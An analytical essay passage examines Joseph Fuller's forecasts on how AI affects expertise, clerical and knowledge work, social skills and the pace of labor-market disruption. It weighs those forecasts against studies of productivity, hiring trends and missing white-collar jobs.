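Fuller says both that expertise is worth more and that AI lowers the technical barriers to some jobs. These claims are compatible if AI reduces the premium on technical skills like programming but not on knowledge of a field like accounting. In its coding study, Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, and that expertise in the subject helped them, not skill at coding. An accountant who can't program may be able to build good accounting software because they know what it should do.

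Fuller's example of the contract lawyer fits less well. He says it takes knowledge of the field to catch a confabulation, and the English major the company might now hire is more likely to miss one than the student with the top grade. Legal knowledge loses its premium if the AI is reliable enough that nobody needs to check it. Otherwise, the company still needs that knowledge, either in the new lawyer or in someone who reviews their work.

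Fuller gives a better example, website design, where AI builds the basic frame and a person supplies the strategy and original content. Someone who can't code can still see whether a page loads, while a flaw in a contract may stay hidden until there is a dispute. AI should therefore create more opportunities for newcomers in work where they can tell good output from bad without the skill that AI has replaced.

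Newcomers also seem to need some relevant skill before AI can help them much. The consultants who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics when they used ChatGPT. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI lets people at a large UK firm do the tasks of another occupation. AI helped more with conceiving ideas than with executing them, and it stopped helping when people lacked enough expertise, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. This suggests that AI makes it easier to move between neighboring occupations but helps much less when someone has no related skills.

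### How long will the premium last?

Fuller limits the claim about expertise to "current AI". On MINDWORKS they described a break-even line, the level of experience at which a person becomes a better choice than AI, and said it is probably rising. Fuller wouldn't guess where it would settle.

Fuller told Charter that AI might learn to replicate human expertise and then go beyond it, in which case experts "will be training bot replacements". Something like the first step happened in the customer-support study, where the AI made the best agents' knowledge available to the others. Brynjolfsson told Stanford HAI that the best agents may have gained little because the AI's recommendations already captured what they knew.

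The same could happen to the context engineer. Fuller says decision software such as Aera's learns from how people react to its recommendations. Each time an employee overrules the software to keep a supplier, it gains an example of when to break the rule. Harvard D3's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* (2026) describes a similar tension in AI that learns directly from how people work, starting with the assistants that now join their meetings.

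Catching confabulations may not remain a human job either. Fuller expects some AI systems to monitor others under strict rules, and he doubts that even a distinguished physician can match an AI that draws on enormous medical datasets. If he is right, the second reason for the premium weakens as the monitoring improves.

Fuller hopes AI will also help beginners learn faster. The AI tutors Fuller imagines would recognize perhaps eight or ten types of learner in a company, predict where each is likely to go wrong, and alert the worker or their supervisor. Fuller says, without naming the research, that AI coaching is already within single-digit percentage points of human coaching on several measures.

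The evidence so far suggests that whether people learn from AI depends on what they use it for. In Anand and Idan's trial, where the aim was to learn, students with ChatGPT did better on average in the final exam. A map of the main concepts also reduced the gap between novices. In customer support, Business Data Solutions notes signs of learning that lasted when the tool was down. But the consultants retained no measurable technical knowledge, and the programmers in *(Im)Paired Programming* who used agents largely lost their advantage when they had to extend their code without the agents. A tutor that makes people work through a problem would probably teach them more than an agent that finishes it, but they would get less done that day.

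Whether tutors can help enough depends on how fast the experience a worker needs to be a better choice than AI increases. If a worker now needs two years' experience and the requirement rises by six months every year, a beginner catches up after four years. With a tutor that teaches one and a half years' worth of skill each year, they catch up after two. If the requirement rises by a full year every year, only a beginner with a tutor catches up, and somebody has to pay them for the four years it takes.

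## Will established middle-skill and knowledge workers be displaced or made more productive?

Experience protects workers from AI only in jobs where experience makes people much better at the work. An accounts payable clerk with 20 years of experience may apply the payment rules no better than a colleague with two. A consulting partner has probably learned far more in 20 years, but the firm may still earn much of its revenue from work that AI can do. Fuller expects AI to make many established workers more productive, but he also expects some of their jobs to disappear.

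### Clerks and their next jobs

Clerks are typical middle-skill workers, whose jobs need more than a high-school education but less than a four-year degree. Fuller argues for automating their work partly because AI is more consistent. When a company emails its clerks about new payment rules, a clerk may misread the email, leave it unopened, or pay a favorite supplier early anyway. Fuller said on MINDWORKS that AI applies the new rule exactly and at once, and takes over tasks that workers often find the most tedious. But losing those tasks is little help to a clerk whose job consists mostly of them.

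Even so, automating clerical work doesn't always eliminate many clerical jobs. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, studied how Ricoh, a digital services company, used language models to process insurance claims. Cappelli told Fortune in January 2026 that the operation had tripled its performance while its staff fell from 44 to 39. At three times the productivity, about 15 people could have handled the old workload. Ricoh kept the others because volumes grew and people still had to follow up on problem claims.

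Clerks who lose their jobs may struggle to find good new ones. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that 11 million US workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs in the next decade. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid 40% of the workforce, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification. These figures are a consultancy's projections, and they cover other kinds of automation as well as AI.

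Fuller's older research on hiring suggests another obstacle. Advertising Week's *Bridging the Workforce Divide with Harvard's Joseph Fuller* explains that hiring software relies heavily on job history. If someone who has had three fast-food jobs applies to be a marketing analyst, the software treats them as a fast-food worker. A displaced clerk could easily have the same problem.

Many employers have dropped their degree requirements, but Fuller said that only about 3.5% of the jobs opened up this way had gone to people without degrees. He blames this partly on the risk to the hiring manager. Nobody questions the decision to hire a graduate who then fails in the job, but if someone without a degree fails, the manager's boss may well say to go back to hiring graduates.

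Community colleges are an obvious place to retrain, but Fuller thinks most employers treat them badly. A truck manufacturer with a faulty engine would work with the engine supplier to fix it. The same company will complain about a college's graduates without telling the college whether its courses are out of date or offering its students paid placements. Fuller also criticizes college leaders for too often asking companies for jobs and donations instead of finding out what the companies need. He estimates that only 50 to 80 large colleges have active partnerships with employers, so a clerk who retrains elsewhere may be taking a course that no employer has reviewed.

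### Lawyers, consultants and software engineers

Fuller made his boldest forecast about knowledge workers, people paid mainly for analysis, judgment or writing, early on. Thier (2023), in *Harvard's future of work professor sees one job in particular disappearing*, reported that he expected routine contract lawyers, who write standard documents, to be the first to disappear and to lose 90% of their billable hours. If demand for contracts stayed the same, one lawyer could then do the work of ten.

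The forecast had no date, so it is hard to prove wrong. It is also hard to check, because official US job statistics count lawyers as one occupation, and the total might not show a collapse in routine contract work. Fewer billable hours also don't necessarily mean less business. A firm that charges a fixed price per contract could cut the hours by 90% and keep all of the revenue.

AI has improved at legal work, and on MINDWORKS Fuller called it "excellent" in that field. But regulation and risk hold back its use in law, as they do in finance and medicine, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, which covers the period to mid-2025.

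Such forecasts can be wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, although AI is now well established in medical imaging. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports. An aging population also needs more scans. Fuller's forecast is more likely to be right than Hinton's because it concerns only lawyers whose work is mostly one routine task.

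In the OpenAI interview, Fuller predicted that at least half of professional services revenue would suffer. Total revenue could still fall by much less than half. For example, if half of a firm's revenue shrinks by a fifth, its total revenue falls by 10%.

Fuller's reason is that much consulting is "information arbitrage". A client's sales, finance and production departments each hold part of the answer to a question, and the consultants go from one to another, combine what they find with their knowledge of the market, and present the result. Software that draws on all the client's data could answer many such questions in seconds. Fuller would tell a firm's partners that this is the last year they deliver PowerPoint slides as a product, and that from now on they deliver bots. But Fuller expects companies to need a lot of help reorganizing around AI, so consultants who move quickly could replace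 some of the lost work.

There is no sign yet of a general fall in demand for white-collar work. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in the main white-collar industries kept growing for three years while employment shrank. But these industries produce more than 40% of US GDP, so consulting could be doing badly without much effect on the total.

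In software, Fuller's prediction concerns individual contributors, who are past entry level but manage nobody. They make up about 60% of the staff in Fuller and Accenture's model of a software platform company. A company of 1,000 might have 600 of these engineers and 100 supervisors, or six per supervisor. If AI makes the engineers 60% more productive, 375 can produce the same output, or fewer than four per supervisor.

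That assumes the company keeps all its supervisors. It could instead cut them to 63 and still have about six engineers for each, so the number of engineers could fall without changing the ratio that Fuller expects to shift. Some companies are cutting managers too. QOSHE's *White-collar payrolls have now contracted for 31 straight months* (2026) describes Amazon's plan to eliminate 16,000 corporate jobs, partly to remove layers of bureaucracy.

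Demand for engineers has weakened. Software development vacancies on the job site Indeed stood at 68% of their February 2020 level in mid-December 2025, according to *Spooked by AI and Layoffs, White-Collar Workers See Their Security Slip Away*. Marketing vacancies had held up better, at 81%. The engineers who remain may still be in a strong position. Fuller expects companies that fail to keep their experienced staff to pay heavily to hire engineers from other companies.

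### Social skills

The hypothetical clerk used earlier to explain exposure spent 16 hours of a 40-hour week, or 40%, talking to suppliers. After AI saved 20 hours of other work, those 16 hours made up 80% of what remained. This is essentially why Fuller expects social skills to become more valuable. He counts communication, negotiation and being comfortable with strangers as social skills, along with empathy.

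A skill can become a larger part of a job without earning workers more, because pay also depends on how many people have the skill. Fuller thinks good social skills will stay scarce because people mostly learn them in childhood and find it much harder to catch up by their early twenties.

On MINDWORKS, Fuller inferred that employers will increasingly want women. Fuller said that women make up 58% of US college students and outperform men on social skills by 25% to 33%, so they will be a growing share of people with both social skills and a proven ability to learn. Fuller gave no source for either figure. The 58% is in line with official counts of undergraduates, but the social skills gap means little unless we know which test was used, because a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. If women average 5 and men 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, women score 25% higher. If the same answers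 are numbered from 0 to 6, the averages become 4 and 3, and women score 33% higher.

Women already in work may not gain overall, even if the gap is real. College enrollment mostly concerns future workers, and women hold most American clerical jobs, which Fuller considers among the easiest to automate.

### Why disruption has been slow

Fuller expects the benefits of AI to take about a decade to arrive and thinks the harms may come first. AI could make work less tedious, make it easier to start a business, and help a shrinking working-age population support children and retirees. But many companies may use it to cut costs instead of to grow, and some workers may be left without access to it. If the harms do come first, an established worker, such as a clerk who loses a job at 58, may retire before the benefits arrive.

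Generative AI has not yet caused large-scale disruption. Boles reported in September 2026 that Fuller attributes much of the delay to companies' clumsy implementation. Fuller had argued in more detail in 2025 that most companies ask how AI can improve their current process, when they should ask how to rebuild the process around it. He compares the first approach to giving Napoleon's cavalry a lightsaber.

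Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a clerk pays a bill in six steps of five minutes each. If the company uses AI for one step, the clerk's work falls from 30 minutes to 25. If the company redesigns the whole process, AI might pay nine bills out of ten by itself while the clerk spends the full 30 minutes on the tenth, which brings the clerk's average down to three minutes per bill.

Redesign is expensive, partly because the company has to keep the old process running while it builds the new one. Fuller says many companies run a small experiment, get a disappointing result and use it as a reason to hold back. They also leave too many employees without useful tools. Fortune (2026) reported on a Great Place to Work survey of nearly 4,000 workers in 25 countries. In the survey, 82% of executives but only 38% of individual contributors said their company provided AI tools that helped them do their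 job better.

Fuller's advice to executives is uncomfortable for their staff, because the company that followed it in the example needs only a tenth of the clerks' time to pay the same bills. Brookings likewise suggests that the biggest risk to jobs may come from companies that re-engineer whole workflows. It notes that 77% of businesses' tasks on Claude's programming interface were for automation, while about half of ordinary chatbot use was for augmentation. Fuller says companies should use the redesign to grow, but that growth would have to come from work other than paying bills.

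Cappelli agrees that companies need to reorganize work but emphasizes the cost much more. At Ricoh, the language models could process claims well from the start, but they cost three times as much as the employees. A team of six, including three outside consultants, then spent a year getting the system to work, and the consultants charged about $500,000. Even then, Cappelli said, Ricoh was paying about $200,000 a month for AI, more than its whole payroll for the task had been.

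Ricoh told Fortune that the project broke even in less than a year and cut total costs by about 15%. The two accounts seem to conflict if they measure the same thing, since Ricoh still employs 39 people and also pays for the AI. Both could be right if the old operation had large costs besides pay, or if Ricoh meant the cost per claim.

Whether Fuller or Cappelli is right affects how soon companies are likely to change. If companies are slow because they manage AI badly, one competitor that manages it well could force the others to change quickly. But if they are slow because change is expensive, they may reasonably wait until it gets cheaper. Ricoh's experience offers some support for both views. The project needed a great deal of work, but the company has since extended AI to harder tasks, and in January it expected to automate some workflows partly or fully within 6 to 12 months.

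Cappelli also looked at units of Mastercard, Royal Bank of Canada and Jabil, an electronics manufacturer, and found successful projects with no job cuts. These cases suggest that good implementation doesn't necessarily displace workers quickly, though four hand-picked successes can't show what usually happens.

Doug Elmendorf, a Harvard economist and former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Boles that significant job losses were very likely over the next couple of decades, but that most of the people affected would find new work. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work through four scenarios without saying how likely each is. Two involve no loss of jobs. In another, new jobs emerge but the number of workers still falls by 2%, because unemployment rises by one percentage point and labor force participation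 falls by one. In the most severe, the number of workers falls by 6%.

The 2% scenario would leave about 3 million people out of work at any one time. For comparison, researchers estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million U.S. jobs in total between 2000 and 2007. Dynan and colleagues stress that the speed of displacement matters as well as its size. If demand for an occupation falls slowly, older workers retire and young people choose other careers, so employers lay off fewer people. On this view, the clumsiness Fuller complains about gives workers time to adjust.

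### The missing white-collar jobs

Overall unemployment shows little sign of disruption. It reached 4.6% in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rising unemployment puts threat of AI competition in stark relief* (2026), but had fallen to about 4.1% by September 2026, helped by hiring in healthcare. Workers without degrees have done relatively well. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, cites a Burning Glass Institute analysis that found the gap between their unemployment rate and that of graduates had shrunk.

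White-collar employment looks much worse. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, helped to found, reported that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number at about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring, not to layoffs.

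The size of the shortfall depends on the job growth trend assumed. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019, used a somewhat different set of industries, and got a gap twice as large. With a base of 32 million jobs, raising the assumed annual growth rate by half a percentage point adds 1.1 million jobs to the shortfall over seven years. Every such estimate rests on a guess about how many people employers would have hired without AI, which nobody can observe.

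The size of the shortfall also doesn't show what caused it. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Pandemic overhiring explains the fall since 2023 better than it explains the gap, because correcting it should bring employment back to the old path, not 1.5 million below it, unless employers overcorrected. Interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, could push employment below that path.

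AI is unlikely to have started the decline in white-collar employment, which peaked in November 2022 on the measure Axios used in February 2026. ChatGPT came out that same month, so companies had not yet had time to reorganize around it. AI could still have deepened the decline later. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

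A company might produce more with fewer workers because AI has made them more productive, or because it cut staff it never needed. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) suggests that some employers may instead be cutting costs because they expect AI to raise productivity. Workers who lose their jobs this way would be displaced because of AI before it could do their work.

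Announced layoffs are also a poor guide to how many workers AI is displacing. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* that Oxford Economics doubted companies were replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. Cappelli points out that investors often reward layoffs, which gives executives a reason to announce them and attribute them to AI.

Of the three forecasts, Cappelli's fits the low level of layoffs best, but it explains the missing hires less well, because a company can stop hiring without paying for an expensive redesign. Fuller's fits both but is hard to test, because few job losses can mean that companies are implementing AI badly and many can mean that they have improved. A fair test would compare employment a few years later at companies that redesigned their work with employment at similar companies that only added AI to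 it. Elmendorf says the effects so far have "very little predictive power" for the next 5 to 15 years, so the 2026 figures can't count for or against his forecast.

A recession may provide better evidence sooner. Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab told Fortune (2026) that a recession would be AI's next big test in the labor market, because companies under pressure have more reason to adopt AI on a large scale. If AI is displacing workers, she expects big changes in the mix of jobs people hold and in how long they stay unemployed.
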